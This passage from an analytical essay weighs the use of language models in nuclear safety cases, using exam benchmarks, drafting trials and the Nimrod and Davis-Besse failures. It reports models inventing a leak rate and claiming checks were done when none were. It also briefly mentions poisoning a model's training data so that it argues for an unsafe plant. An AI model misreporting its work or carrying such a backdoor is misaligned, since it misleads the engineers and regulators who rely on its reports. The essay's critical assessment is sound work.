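The fuel errors also show a weakness in the sentence check. The search had returned NRC guidance for other types of reactor, and the model followed it. The check compares a sentence only with the passages the search returned, so it passes a sentence that is faithful to the wrong passage. It would probably have missed the error in Idaho's leak rate too, because a sentence with 10,500 closely resembles one with 5,500.

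What the system can detect depends on the list it starts from. It can report that the documents contain nothing on a topic in the NRC's guidance, but it cannot check whether the guidance itself omits a hazard specific to this reactor. For pump A, it could flag a missing maintenance history if the template includes one, but it would not identify the plant's new lubricant, which no template mentions, as a possible cause of the falling flow.

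### Exam questions

Recall is easier to grade than drafting, because exam questions have agreed answers. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (Hwang, Lee and Alam, 2026) tests models on 14 engineering fundamentals exams, seven for each of the two main types of American reactor. The NRC set these exams for prospective reactor operators until 2021. Each has 50 multiple-choice questions with four options, and the pass mark is 80%, with no rounding up.

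The researchers tested Gemma 4 31B, a freely available Google model that runs on a single workstation without an internet connection, because plants often can't send their documents to an outside company. In its original form, the model answered 52% of the questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, and passed none of the exam papers.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model (trained it further on examples of the task) using 3,577 questions from the NRC's published question bank, with explanations written by a stronger model. They also let it look up passages in government textbooks during the exam. It answered 79.8% of questions correctly and passed eight of the 14 papers. Given the number of questions, its underlying accuracy could plausibly be from 76.6% to 82.6%. Hwang and colleagues don't claim that the model passes the exam, and they point out that a person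 who passed eight of 14 sittings would not count as reliably qualified.

The exam may also demand less understanding than its name suggests. The NRC took 40 of the 50 questions on each exam directly from the question bank, so a candidate who had memorised the bank could reach the pass mark without understanding any of it. Hwang and colleagues removed every training question whose text matched an exam question, but they left in the original versions of questions the NRC had reworded, which may have helped the model a little.

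Fine-tuning left weak spots that the model's average score doesn't show. On the 2015 exam paper for boiling water reactors, the fine-tuned model scored 68%, about 11 points below its average for that reactor type. The original model had scored less than 4 points below its own average. The researchers attributed the difference to topics that the training questions hardly covered, and they warn that a model deployed at a plant would give no sign of such a gap. Much of what an engineer needs to know about a plant is in diagrams, but accuracy on questions with a diagram slipped from 71 to 68%, while accuracy on text-only questions rose from 47 to 83%.

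These exam papers do not cover a plant's technical specifications, its emergency procedures or anything else specific to one site. The decision on pump A depends on this kind of local knowledge. Human candidates also had to pass a separate written exam and an operating test.

Mapes and colleagues tested language models on 450 questions that software generated from the Farley nuclear plant's licence amendment request. Another model graded the answers from 0 to 100. AiVA did best, with an average of 58.7. When it could also search for relevant documents, its score fell to 52.7 with one search method and 46.3 with another. Only the weakest model gained much from searching. These results weaken a common argument that retrieval makes language models reliable enough for nuclear work, since a search that returns the wrong pages can cause a model to miss a question it would otherwise have got right.

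In a separate trial, a model had to say whether the containment spray system raises or lowers the pressure in certain accidents. It correctly answered that the spray lowers it, but it expanded MSLB, the abbreviation for main steam-line break, as "Minor Stationary Leak". A steam-line break is one of the large accidents that the containment must withstand, so anyone who believed the explanation would badly misunderstand what the spray is for.

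The strongest models that Mapes and colleagues tried did far better, reaching up to 100% accuracy on expert-verified answers. They typically took eight minutes per question, and a slight change to the wording could produce a wrong answer. An engineer usually asks a question only once, and so has no way of knowing whether different wording would have changed the answer.

### Calculation and risk analysis

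None of these tests measures whether a language model can carry out a safety calculation. The operator papers contain equations, but the results don't separate calculation questions from recall questions. The Department of Energy says that Gordian includes physics tools, so that its output is "computed and verified, not inferred", but it doesn't mention the reviewing expert repeating any calculations.

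An AI model need not do the physics itself if it can prepare input for simulation codes that engineers already trust. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory tried this, among other research tasks, in a one-day workshop in May 2025, where 14 teams worked with ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and other models (Almeldein, Alnaggar and colleagues, 2025, *Exploring the Capabilities of the Frontier Large Language Models*). The teams that needed SCALE and MCNP, two codes for simulating the behaviour of neutrons and radiation, could not get the models to write working input. One team, studying how to raise the power of a pressurised water reactor, got a reasonable outline of how to connect the different simulations but no working input.

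The trial lasted only one day. Access to these codes is restricted, so the models had probably seen few examples of correct input. Models have since become much better at programming, and a plant could give them the manuals, so the result may already be out of date.

Input can run without errors and still be wrong. Software can do the arithmetic for pump A correctly but give a useless forecast if the flow is falling because of a growing crack. To test calculation properly, researchers would have to grade the model's assumptions as well as its arithmetic.

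Researchers have also begun to apply language models to parts of probabilistic risk assessment. One early step in such an assessment is to classify initiating events, the faults that start accident sequences. *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025) cites a 2025 method by Xian and colleagues that uses a language model to do this for American reactors that are shut down. *Constructing Dynamic Master Logic Models as Knowledge Graphs for Complex System Diagnostics* (2026) is about using language models to build logic models, which map how a system's functions depend on its equipment.

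A later step is the fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from a failure, such as the loss of all cooling water, to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. *JFTA-Bench* (2026) tests how well language models use such trees to track and analyse malfunctions. Following a tree is a useful skill, but it is different from noticing that a branch is missing. A model could correctly trace every path in a tree that treats pumps A and B as independent without raising the possibility that one maintenance crew makes the same mistake on both. In the earlier two-pump calculation, leaving out that shared cause made the accident look about eleven times rarer than it was.

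Researchers could test for this directly by taking a finished risk assessment, deleting a shared cause that the analysts had found, and checking whether a model identifies it. They would also have to count the spurious causes the model suggests, since a model that lists every conceivable problem would find the deleted one but be of little use.

Human reliability analysis, which estimates how often people will make a given mistake under given conditions, is harder to turn into a test. A benchmark needs correct answers, but specialists can reasonably disagree about how likely a tired crew is to misread an alarm. A model could match one specialist's estimates closely without anyone knowing whether those estimates were right.

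### How old the models are

Much of this evidence comes from models that their developers have since replaced. GPT-4o, which produced the Idaho chapter and AiVA's drafts, was 29 months old in October 2026. In most of the Farley work, the other models that wrote text or answered questions had three to four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compared with more than 100 billion for AiVA. Mandelli and colleagues don't name their model, but it could take in only about a quarter as much text at once as GPT-4o. Even GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.6, the newest models in the Idaho comparison, have successors.

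Newer models probably make fewer crude errors, such as the invented leak rate. The Idaho scores suggest this, but one section is too little text to show how rare the errors have become. If the section contained 30 checkable facts and the model got them all right, its error rate could still be nearly one in ten, because a model with that rate would get all 30 right about one time in 20.

It is less clear that better models will stop claiming that someone made checks when nobody did. These claims came from genuine requests that the researchers supplied as examples, and a more capable model may imitate the examples more convincingly. Nobody has published a repeat of the Farley drafting test with a current model that would settle the question.

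Nuclear users also tend to get new models late. In February 2026 the government cloud service that Idaho used offered no OpenAI text model newer than the GPT-4 series. GPT-4o was due to be retired there at the end of March, and its planned replacement, GPT-5.1, dated from November 2025. Plants that keep their documents off the internet are limited to models they can run themselves, as Hwang and colleagues were. Tests of older or smaller models may therefore be closer to what these users have than tests of the newest ones.

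## Benefit: the case for using AI in safety judgement

The invented leak rate and the false claims about completed checks count against AI only if people do the same work better. Supporters of AI doubt that people always do, and they think that doing without AI carries risks of its own. Their case has five steps:

1. Human safety analysis is fallible and inconsistent.
2. AI can search more operating experience, and compare more documents, than any team of people.
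3. The time that experts save on routine work goes to hard questions.
4. Delay has safety costs.
5. So refusing AI is not the cautious default.

Much of this case appears in a British review, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025). The prime minister had asked the economist John Fingleton that year to lead a taskforce on making nuclear projects faster and cheaper without making them less safe. The review made 47 recommendations, including a programme, paid for by government and industry, to speed up the use of AI as a tool for experts. Ministers agreed to set up such a programme in *Building our nuclear nation* (UK government, March 2026). Fingleton took the merits of nuclear power as given, since the government had already committed to building more.

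### Human analysts disagree

The clearest evidence of inconsistency comes from human reliability analysis, which estimates human error. In the 1980s the European Commission's research centre at Ispra, in Italy, gave the same problems to fifteen teams from eleven countries. Their estimates differed by factors of ten, a hundred or more. They differed both when separate teams used the same method and when one team used several methods.

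The Ispra teams had no correct answer to compare their estimates with, but a later exercise, the International HRA Empirical Study, provided one. Researchers at Halden, in Norway, put 14 crews of reactor operators through simulated accidents, while about a dozen teams of analysts predicted how likely the crews were to fail. In one accident, a tube burst in a steam generator, reactor water leaked into the steam system, and the crew had to identify the leaking generator and isolate it. In the standard version, all but one crew did this in the time allowed. In a harder version, without the usual radiation readings, half the crews took too long. The analysts' estimates for the same action often differed by more than a factor of ten, and for some actions by more than a factor of a hundred.

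In an American follow-up study, at least two teams applied each method, so that the method's effect could be separated from the analyst's. Teams using the same method disagreed, sometimes by a factor of ten or more.

Differences this large can change what a plant does. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 10,000 years and the crew must then start a pump by hand. One team estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance that the crew fails, and another estimates 1 in 10. The accident would happen once in 10 million years by the first estimate and once in 100,000 years by the second. The licensee might rewrite the procedure based on the second estimate but not the first.

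Regulators can be inconsistent too. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's interim report (2025) found apparent examples of staff in the same regulator taking different lines. Fingleton describes a case from the British assessment of a Japanese boiling water reactor. Some inspectors objected to the position of its spent fuel pool, which is standard for that type, because of a 30 cm limit on lifting at Sizewell B, a different type of reactor. One alternative would have needed a 230-metre ramp, and some would have increased the risk. ONR eventually accepted the original design. However, Fingleton doesn't give the inspectors' own reasoning or cite the evidence behind his case studies.

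People can also agree with one another and be wrong. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, cooling water containing boric acid leaked through a cracked nozzle on top of the reactor vessel and corroded the steel. In March 2002 workers found a hole about the size of an American football that went through more than 15 cm of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a centimetre thick was holding back the coolant. Staff had seen acid deposits on the vessel during earlier shutdowns, and rust particles had been clogging filters in the containment building since 1999. In late 2001 NRC staff, worried about cracked nozzles in reactors of this kind, drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of the year, but the NRC let it run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that a wish to spare the owner money had strongly influenced that decision.

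AI might have connected the deposits, the filters and the warnings about nozzles. But several of the people involved already knew about the deposits and were unwilling to stop and look. Employees had also given the NRC false information about earlier inspections of the vessel, as the owner accepted in a 2006 settlement with prosecutors. A language model that read those statements would have had no reason to doubt them.

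So the first premise is true, but it doesn't show that AI would do better. Removing the inconsistency may even be risky. The spread of estimates at Ispra was useful because anyone who saw it knew not to rely on a single one. If fifteen licensees put the same question to the same model, they may get fifteen similar answers and no warning that all of them are poor. A model would be more useful for providing one extra estimate alongside the team's. If the model's estimate were ten times higher, the team would have a reason to recheck its assumptions, whichever estimate was right.

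### More reading than people can do

Fingleton writes that safety cases and environmental assessments have become so long that no single person can read and understand them. There is even more operating experience to read. An engineer reading a page a minute, full time, would need nearly 500 years to read the 53 million pages behind NIVA's search models.

The second premise is therefore hard to dispute seriously as far as volume goes. It is less clear that reading more leads to noticing more. An engineer at Davis-Besse who asked why the filters kept clogging would have needed a search tool to return a report about cracked nozzles, even though the report had few words in common with the question. An engineer who already suspected the link could have found that report without AI.

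A supporter can reply that the software could, without being asked, compare every new report with all the old ones and point out possible connections, which no plant could pay people to do. This seems right, and it may be AI's most valuable use here. It would also produce many false connections, which someone would have to check.

The software can only connect what people have written down. Fingleton warns that in organisations that punish dissent, staff don't report hazards early. A search of such a plant's records can find nothing wrong because the hazards were never recorded. An engineer who would have been suspicious of a colleague's silence may still be reassured by that result because the search covered 53 million pages.

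Another solution to documents that nobody can read is to shorten them. Fingleton recommends this, and the UK government wants safety cases to become concise, practical statements that licensees own and understand, with the new practices in place by summer 2027. AI could help by finding repetition and contradictions. It could just as easily hinder the effort, because good search makes long documents easier to use and automatic drafting makes them quicker to produce, which gives consultancies less reason to keep them short.

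### Where the saved hours go

The nuclear industry is short of the people whose time AI is supposed to save. Fingleton puts the British workforce at about 96,000 and the number needed by the early 2030s at about 120,000. Once retirements are included, employers have to find and train some 40,000 people in five years. He expects critical shortages of safety case specialists in particular. He thinks the shortage also lowers the quality of decisions, because inexperienced engineers treat the regulator's guidance as rules instead of working out what the particular hazard requires.

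Software that did the routine work could give experienced engineers more time for such questions, but only if managers chose to use the time that way. Nuclearn's investor claims a saving of 5,600 hours in one case, which is roughly a year's work for three engineers. A manager could have three engineers study ageing pumps, or could leave three posts empty when people retire. Only the first would make the plant safer, but the hours saved would be the same in both cases.

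The industry's funding arrangements don't favour reinvesting the savings from AI. ONR charges licensees for its work, but it can bill only what it spends and can't build up reserves. If AI saves an inspector 100 hours on one site's documents, the simplest result is a smaller bill for that site. The UK government plans to let ONR keep surpluses, which it could then spend on something else. Many contractors have little reason to save hours in the first place, because they work on "cost-plus" terms, under which the customer pays their expenses plus a profit margin.

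Supporters can fairly respond to the fear of job cuts by noting that an industry that needs 40,000 recruits is more likely to move its safety engineers to the next project than to lay them off. But then the same number of experts covers more reactors, and each reactor gets no more expert attention than before, and possibly less. Although that may be a good use of scarce people, it doesn't deliver the promised benefit of more thought about the hard questions at each plant.

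A licensee could make the premise true by deciding in advance how engineers will use the hours saved. It could record how long they spend on drafting before and after it introduces the software, and commit half of any saving to independent checks or to walking round the plant. Neither Fingleton's recommendation on digital tools nor the government's plan to implement it includes such measures.

### What delay costs

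The government's response stresses that "delay has a cost" and calls time a risk factor in its own right. The costs it describes are mainly higher energy bills, slower climate action and weaker national security, rather than radiation risks. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce likewise complained that regulators neglect the cost of delay, and described that cost in terms of money, labour and materials. The claim that delay makes people less safe needs separate support.

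The case for using AI is strongest at old waste sites. Sellafield, in north-west England, keeps decades-old nuclear waste in ponds and silos that fall far short of modern standards, and one of the silos leaks radioactive water into the ground. The waste is a hazard every year until someone moves it to a better store.

As an invented example, suppose a decaying silo has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a serious release, and emptying it carries a further one-off chance of 1 in 1,000. The licensee could start now, or spend two more years on analysis that would halve the risk of the emptying. The analysis would remove a risk of 1 in 2,000, but the wait would add 2 in 1,000, which is four times as much, so the choice that looks more careful is more dangerous. If the silo's yearly risk were only 1 in 10,000, the wait would add 1 in 5,000, which is less than the analysis would remove, so waiting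 would be safer. The right choice therefore depends on the yearly risk, which may be hard to estimate.

An unbuilt reactor can't release anything, so the argument for new reactors rests on the harm from burning gas that they could prevent. Fingleton calculates that one reactor at Hinkley Point C could prevent 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year by generating 12 terawatt hours of electricity. This assumes that all of that electricity would otherwise come from gas, which becomes less certain as Britain builds more wind and solar power. Fingleton also says that burning gas harms people's health, but doesn't estimate by how much. Regulators can't currently weigh such benefits in individual decisions, but the government intends to legislate so that ONR can consider climate, national security and economic growth.

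Even where delay is dangerous, AI reduces it only if it speeds up the work that is holding up the project. Fingleton attributes delay mostly to overlapping regulators, slow ministers, weak incentives to control costs, and fear of blame. Britain's planned underground waste store is an extreme case. An expert committee recommended one in 2006, but the application to drill exploratory boreholes is not due until 2028, and drilling could start in 2030 at the earliest. Communities and planners have to agree on a site, and faster paperwork would do little to speed up that agreement.

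The dispute over radiation targets shows the same thing on a smaller scale. ONR starts from its stopping point for inspectors, a yearly risk of death of 1 in a million. On the standard model, each millisievert of radiation adds a 1 in 20,000 chance of a fatal cancer. Dividing the first risk by the second gives a target of 0.02 millisieverts a year for people living near a site, less than a hundredth of what the average person in Britain receives anyway. Fingleton thinks this is far too strict and that designers spend large sums to meet it. The arithmetic is easy, and most of the time goes on disagreement about whether 1 in a million is the right place to stop, which computing can't settle, and how far the model holds at very low doses.

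Several large savings figures circulate alongside this argument, and few of them have much to do with AI.

| Claimed saving | Who gives the figure | Where it would come from |
|---|---|---|
| More than £100 million | Fingleton | An AI vision system for hazardous clean-up work, developed with Sellafield |
| Perhaps £30 billion over the life of the programme | Fingleton | His reforms as applied to decommissioning, such as fewer lorry journeys with lightly contaminated material |
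| About £94 million and nine months | Fingleton, on the Atomic Weapons Establishment | Arguing successfully for less elaborate earthquake protection at a new facility |
| Billions of pounds and years of time | Fingleton, on Sizewell C | Dropping costly measures with little effect, and faster approvals |
| Hundreds of millions of pounds and months of delay | UK government, on Hinkley Point C and Sizewell C | Better coordination, repeated designs and simpler permits |

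The first figure is the only one that depends on AI. Fingleton calls it a potential saving, but doesn't say whether Sellafield or someone else calculated it, or how. The £30 billion is the taskforce's estimate of what its own proposals would achieve, and the UK government's press release, *Taskforce calls for radical reset of nuclear regulation in UK*, gives it as "tens of billions". Ministers promise much less for the new power stations than Fingleton does. The Atomic Weapons Establishment saved nearly as much as the AI system might, and did it by having engineers defend their judgement to the regulator.

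All these savings are also in money. They make people safer only if someone spends them on emptying the silos sooner.

### Is refusing AI the cautious choice?

Opponents can point out that the present system works, despite its inconsistency. Fingleton himself calls the British safety record excellent. Defence in depth exists because analysts make mistakes, and a tenfold error in one estimate seldom decides whether a reactor is safe. On this view, a licensee that brings in AI replaces errors it has learned to manage with ones that nobody has characterised.

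A good record is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Britain has nine operating reactors. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a severe accident every year, which would be alarmingly high, there would still be a 76% chance that all nine would run for 30 years without one. We therefore can't use a clean record over that period to tell a safe system from a fairly dangerous one. For the same reason, a licensee that has used AI for five years without an accident has learned very little about whether it is safe.

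Supporters have a better argument based on the ALARP duty in British law. If a search tool is cheap and regularly finds relevant failures that engineers have missed, the licensee needs a reason not to use it, and having managed without it in the past is not a valid reason. The government plans to define in legislation when a cost is grossly disproportionate, which may move the threshold, but a cheap and effective check would pass almost any version of the test.

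This argument works only when AI is an extra precaution. A licensee that uses AI to replace an existing check has removed a precaution and saved money, which the duty to reduce risk does not justify. Fingleton warns that when managers stress cost and schedule without putting safety first, staff may choose quick delivery over understanding the hazard, and that a drive to simplify can become a pretext for shortcuts. Managers under pressure over cost and schedule are also the most likely to want AI as a substitute for existing checks.

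### A second reader or a substitute

Suppose a plant files 15,000 condition reports a year, five of which contain early signs of a serious fault. Engineers spend 15 minutes reading each report and, on average, recognise four of the five. Software also picks out four of the five, and wrongly flags 2% of the other reports, or about 300. This example assumes that engineers recognise a real fault once the software has pointed to it.

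If the software is a second reader, the engineers carry on as before and also recheck the 304 flagged reports, which takes them 76 hours a year. If their misses and the software's are independent, only 4% of faults get past both, and the plant misses one serious fault every five years instead of one every year.

If the software is a substitute, the engineers read only the 304 reports and save about 3,670 hours, but the plant still misses one serious fault a year. Whether the plant becomes safer depends entirely on how the engineers use that time.

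The second reader's advantage shrinks, or in the worst case disappears, if the software and the engineers tend to miss the same reports, or if the engineers read less carefully because they know the software is there. But as long as the engineers read as carefully as before, the plant loses only the 76 hours.

The arguments for AI therefore support two different uses. Human error and the volume of records are reasons to add AI to a plant's existing checks, whereas saving time and shortening delays are reasons to let it replace something, since an extra check takes time. Fingleton and the government both describe AI as a tool in the hands of experts, which sounds like an addition, but both count on the speed that comes from replacement.

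Engineers spend many hours finding old test results, formatting documents and copying values between tables. None of this work counts as a safety check, so a plant can give it to AI without losing one, provided that someone still compares the values with their source. The plant could use part of the time saved for a review by a second reader.

That form of the argument holds despite the objections, and a licensee could act on it now. But to claim the 3,670 hours, the plant would have to show that the software misses no more serious faults than its engineers do. At five such faults a year, running the two side by side for five years would give it only 25 cases to judge by.

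## Expertise: whether writing the safety case is part of being safe

Guerra and Khlaaf's November 2025 report for the AI Now Institute contains the main argument in principle against letting software write the safety case. They would object even if a plant could show that its software misses no more faults and makes no more drafting errors than its engineers do.

The argument starts from the purpose of licensing, which is to ensure that the people responsible for a hazard understand and control it. ONR's 2014 principles require a licensee to demonstrate both "through a comprehensive and systematic process of safety assessment". In that process, engineers look for ways the plant could fail, compare possible designs and work out why the chosen one is safe. The documents record what they have learned. If a tool produces the documents without the process, they record an understanding that nobody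 at the plant has.

An engineer who has to write down why pump A may stay in service must decide whether its flow will keep falling at a steady rate. She may realise that she has no reason to think it will, and look for one. If software writes the page for her and supplies a reason, she may never discover that she had none.

This reasoning assumes that engineers gain their understanding of a plant by writing its safety case and would not gain it some other way. Guerra and Khlaaf cite good authority for their account of what licensing is for, but they cite no study in which engineers who wrote a safety case understood the plant better than engineers who reviewed one.

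### The argument from errors and the proposed ban

Guerra and Khlaaf also argue that language models make too many mistakes for the job. They cite an OpenAI test from November 2024 in which GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude each answered fewer than half of the short factual questions correctly. They also cite press reports from 2025 that newer models hallucinated more than older ones and that OpenAI had conceded that hallucinations cannot be eliminated. In a study of medical questions, small changes in wording cut accuracy by up to 38%.

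Much of this evidence is getting old, and some of it was never closely relevant, because answering quiz questions is a different task from drafting a chapter from a plant's own documents. In the Idaho comparison, the two newer chatbots made fewer factual errors than GPT-4o. That is evidence against the claim about newer models, but the comparison covered only one section of text.

They also compare these scores with the 95 to 99% reliability expected of nuclear systems, but the percentages measure different things. A pump that starts 99 times in 100 has a backup for the time it fails. A 300-sentence chapter that is 99% true has three false sentences, and these may be as minor as a wrong page number or as serious as a wrong leak limit for the containment. Guerra and Khlaaf warn that the most minute mistake can have catastrophic consequences. That is possible, but the warning goes too far because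 defence in depth allows for mistakes in safety cases.

The most relevant work they cite is a March 2025 NASA review by Mallory Graydon and Sarah Lehman, who found no substantiated evidence that language models can write safety arguments or parts of them, and no studies of how automation affects the people who supervise it. Graydon and Lehman doubted that further training would help, because text that sounds like earlier arguments won't contain new knowledge about how such arguments go wrong. The Idaho drafting tests have appeared since, but they do little to answer the researchers' doubt about safety arguments, because the models mostly restated analysis that people had already done.

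The AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* calls on the US federal government to ban generative AI from nuclear permitting, "where safety is at stake". Nearly all its reasons concern accuracy: wrong answers, hallucinations, and a tendency to overgeneralise scientific conclusions. These are weak grounds for a permanent ban because better models would undermine them. The argument from understanding would hold even if every draft were perfect, but the institute touches on it only briefly, in noting that operators must take responsibility for their risks.

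The ban would cover language models that draft licence applications. It would not cover the weld-inspection system, because that system sorts images and generates nothing. The evaluation of pump A would probably be exempt too, since the plant already has its licence. ONR's draft principles, by contrast, allow language models to draft licence applications under conditions.

Guerra and Khlaaf also raise security concerns. An attacker could tamper with a model's training data so that the model writes convincing arguments for an unsafe plant, and confidential designs could leak from an AI company's servers. Running the model on the plant's own machines would prevent that leak, but the plant's operator would still have to trust whoever trained the model.

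### The Nimrod safety case

The closest thing to a test of the argument predates language models. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had escaped, most likely by overflowing during refuelling in the air, and a hot-air duct ignited it. The fire was in a compartment that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. The manufacturers had built the flaws into the aircraft in three stages between about 1969 and 1989.

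The RAF Nimrod XV230 had a safety case, completed 18 months before the fire. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, and its report was published as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The report's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that a properly prepared safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss. The actual safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

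BAE Systems, which had taken over from the original manufacturer, did the first two phases of the work. It left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and the fire hazard from the duct was among them. At the handover, BAE's managers gave the impression that the task was complete. The Ministry of Defence team in charge of the aircraft, which the inquiry said "outsourced its thinking", signed off the reports without reading them carefully. It then did the third phase itself and classed the fire hazard as "tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without having read any of BAE's reports.

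The danger was easy to see. Army Technology reported that Air Commodore George Baber, who had led the ministry's team, told the inquest it was a "fundamental design flaw" to put fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot-air pipe. But the people working on the safety case widely assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years.

In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) told a nuclear industry conference that nobody at the Nimrod's home base had helped draw up the safety case, and that very few people there knew it existed. He called safety cases of this kind "positively dangerous" because they gave people a false sense of security.

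The accident supports much of what Guerra and Khlaaf fear. An organisation can have a fully signed document certifying safety while the people responsible don't understand the hazard. Language models make such documents much faster and cheaper to produce. The Nimrod's took four years and a noticeable sum of money, whereas Gordian generated its 208 pages in a day.

But people wrote the Nimrod safety case themselves, and in four years of writing it they did not learn that the aircraft was dangerous. The ministry's own staff chose the label "tolerable", so outsourcing doesn't fully explain the failure. Writing a safety case therefore doesn't guarantee that the writers will understand the hazard. The accident doesn't show whether they could have understood it without writing the case, and the argument against AI depends on that question.

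Software might even have helped. Chapter 13 of the inquiry's report, hosted online by the RAF veterans' association UKMAMS OBA, criticises managers for failing to monitor trends in leaks or analyse past duct failures, tasks that computers do routinely. A duct had ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004. A search tool that showed the ministry's team the report of that rupture alongside the unresolved fire hazard would have given them another chance to see the danger. Visible gap markers like those in Mandelli and colleagues' drafts would have made it harder to hide the 40% of hazards left unfinished from anyone who opened the document.

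AI could also reduce outsourcing, which critics of paper safety cases have complained about for decades. After the Ladbroke Grove rail crash of 1999, a railway inspector told Lord Cullen's public inquiry that using outside consultants to produce safety cases was "completely ineffective". A report for the same inquiry suggested that employees who help to produce a safety case feel more committed to its arguments. Haddon-Cave wanted the armed forces to write their own safety cases, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the equipment. A small licensee may not have enough engineers to do this, but if a drafting tool did the formatting and copying, three of them might manage a document that the licensee would otherwise buy.

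The same licensee could also replace its consultants with software and put no more thought into the safety case than before. Its engineers could then no longer ask a consultant why he assumed that pump A was wearing steadily. Software asked the same question will generate a plausible reason, but that reason may have had no part in producing the assumption.

### What judgement adds to rules and data

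The RAF wanted the Nimrod's crews involved because they knew things that were not in the paperwork. Engineering judgement draws on this kind of knowledge.

Some expertise is tacit, meaning that people use it without being able to put it fully into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi described this as knowing more than we can tell. *The TEA Set* (1974), by the sociologist Harry Collins, describes British laboratories' attempts to copy a new type of laser. No laboratory succeeded by using published descriptions alone. The ones that got a laser working had been in touch with people who had already built one.

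A fitter who has looked after pump A for ten years may hear that it takes a little longer than usual to run smoothly. He can't say what is wrong, but he wants to open the casing. The pump's file contains two flow readings and nothing about how the pump sounds, so a language model that has processed the whole file has no basis for the same suspicion.

Some tacit knowledge can be turned into data. The plant could fit a vibration sensor, and a narrow model might then detect a crack before the fitter heard anything. Long familiarity can also make people less alert. Nimrods had leaked fuel since the 1970s, and Haddon-Cave describes how the leaks no longer caused alarm. A newcomer, or anyone who saw the number of leaks plotted year by year, might have worried more.

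Knowledge of the plant as built differs because people could write it down but often haven't. Suppose the drawings show that pump A's flow meter measures only the water going to the reactor, but fitters moved the meter years ago and it now also counts 3 litres a second that flow back to the tank through a bypass. Of the 104 litres a second in the latest reading, only 101 reach the reactor. If the meter also reads 2 litres a second too high, the true figure is 99, and the pump is already below its limit.

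A model working from the drawings would do the sum correctly and conclude that the pump has a margin, as would an engineer who never left the office. A more capable model wouldn't help, because the fact it needs isn't in any document the plant could give it. Haddon-Cave found the same weakness in safety cases for old military aircraft, because they described the equipment as designed and left out how it had aged.

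A good engineer may also sense that she has been given the wrong question. The procedure requires her to judge whether pump A will deliver 100 litres a second until the next test, but she also checks whether pump B's flow is falling too. If both pumps draw water through the same clogging strainer, pump A may not be worn at all. Repairing it would achieve nothing, and pump B, the plant's only backup, would be failing for the same reason.

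A language model has its best chance of matching her here, because a blocked strainer is a textbook cause of falling flow. A current model might well suggest it, but someone has to ask for other explanations. An engineer who tells the software to draft an evaluation for keeping pump A in service has already chosen the question, and the draft will probably answer only that.

The request for a "safety case" has a similar bias. Haddon-Cave observed that people writing military safety cases set out to argue that the equipment was safe, instead of examining why it might not be, and tended to reach the answer the customer wanted. He proposed calling the document a "risk case" to change what people looked for. Software can inherit the bias from its examples, as it did when the Farley drafts repeated other plants' assurances about earthquake loads.

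A licensee could instead tell a model to list reasons why the plant might be unsafe. That would suit Haddon-Cave's purpose better than a polished argument for safety, and the engineers would still have to find out which reasons applied.

### Understanding without writing

Defenders of AI drafting can accept that understanding matters and still argue that writing much of a licence application teaches an engineer nothing. Gordian, for instance, mainly rearranged an existing safety analysis into the NRC's format, and an engineer who spent six weeks doing that would mainly learn about the format.

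This seems right for much of the text, but conversion can change the meaning. Gordian had trouble telling a safety limit from an operating range, and an engineer who understood the plant would be less likely to confuse them. The problem is worse when text is converted for another country. Microsoft told the NRC in 2024 that its models could be extended to "multiple regulatory regimes" and produce content in the format and language each required. Guerra and Khlaaf reply that this reduces licensing to formatting and language.

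A strong objection to having a model convert an American application into a British safety case is that the British document must argue that no further precautions are reasonably practicable, which the American one need not do. The model would have no source material for that argument, so it would have to omit it or make one up, and a made-up argument might look complete.

If a passage is so routine that nobody learns from writing it, the licensee should also ask whether anyone needs to read it. Lord Cullen thought that a safety case need not include every detail, and could refer to the methods used and list where to find the rest.

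An expert might also learn as much by questioning a draft as by writing one. She can ask where each number comes from, which faults the draft leaves out, and what would make the conclusion wrong. She might skip these questions if she had written the draft herself. This argument is plausible for someone who already knows the plant, but less so for a beginner, who may not know what to ask. The effect on skills over a career is a separate problem.

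The Nimrod's managers had every opportunity to question a draft of its safety case. According to the inquiry's summary, QinetiQ's staff asked no intelligent questions at the key meetings, and Haddon-Cave says the final handover took place during a PowerPoint session. A licensee that buys drafting software to save time has a reason to keep the questioning short. Guerra and Khlaaf expect careful checking to take longer than writing, and cite an experiment in which experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with AI. Programming is different work, and the tools dated from early 2025, but a licensee can't assume that questioning an AI draft will take no extra time.

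The order of work may matter. Before opening the software's draft evaluation of pump A, the engineer could take ten minutes to write down what might be causing the falling flow and what evidence would change her mind. She could then compare the two and find any causes missing from her notes or from the draft. If she read the draft first, it would be harder to tell which ideas were her own.

Researchers could test this dispute by having one group of engineers write the analysis of an unfamiliar cooling system while another group spends the same number of hours critically reviewing an AI draft of it. Both groups would then try to diagnose, without the documents, a fault that neither document covered. If the second group did as well as the first, Guerra and Khlaaf's argument would lose its main premise. If the second group did worse, relying on an AI draft would reduce safety even when the draft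 was perfect.

The best reply is that most people who depend on a safety case did not help write it. A reactor may run for decades, long after most of the people who wrote its safety case have left, and its operators have to learn the reasons for a pump's limit from training and from the document. If AI makes the document clearer, more people at the plant may understand it, even if its author understands it slightly less well.

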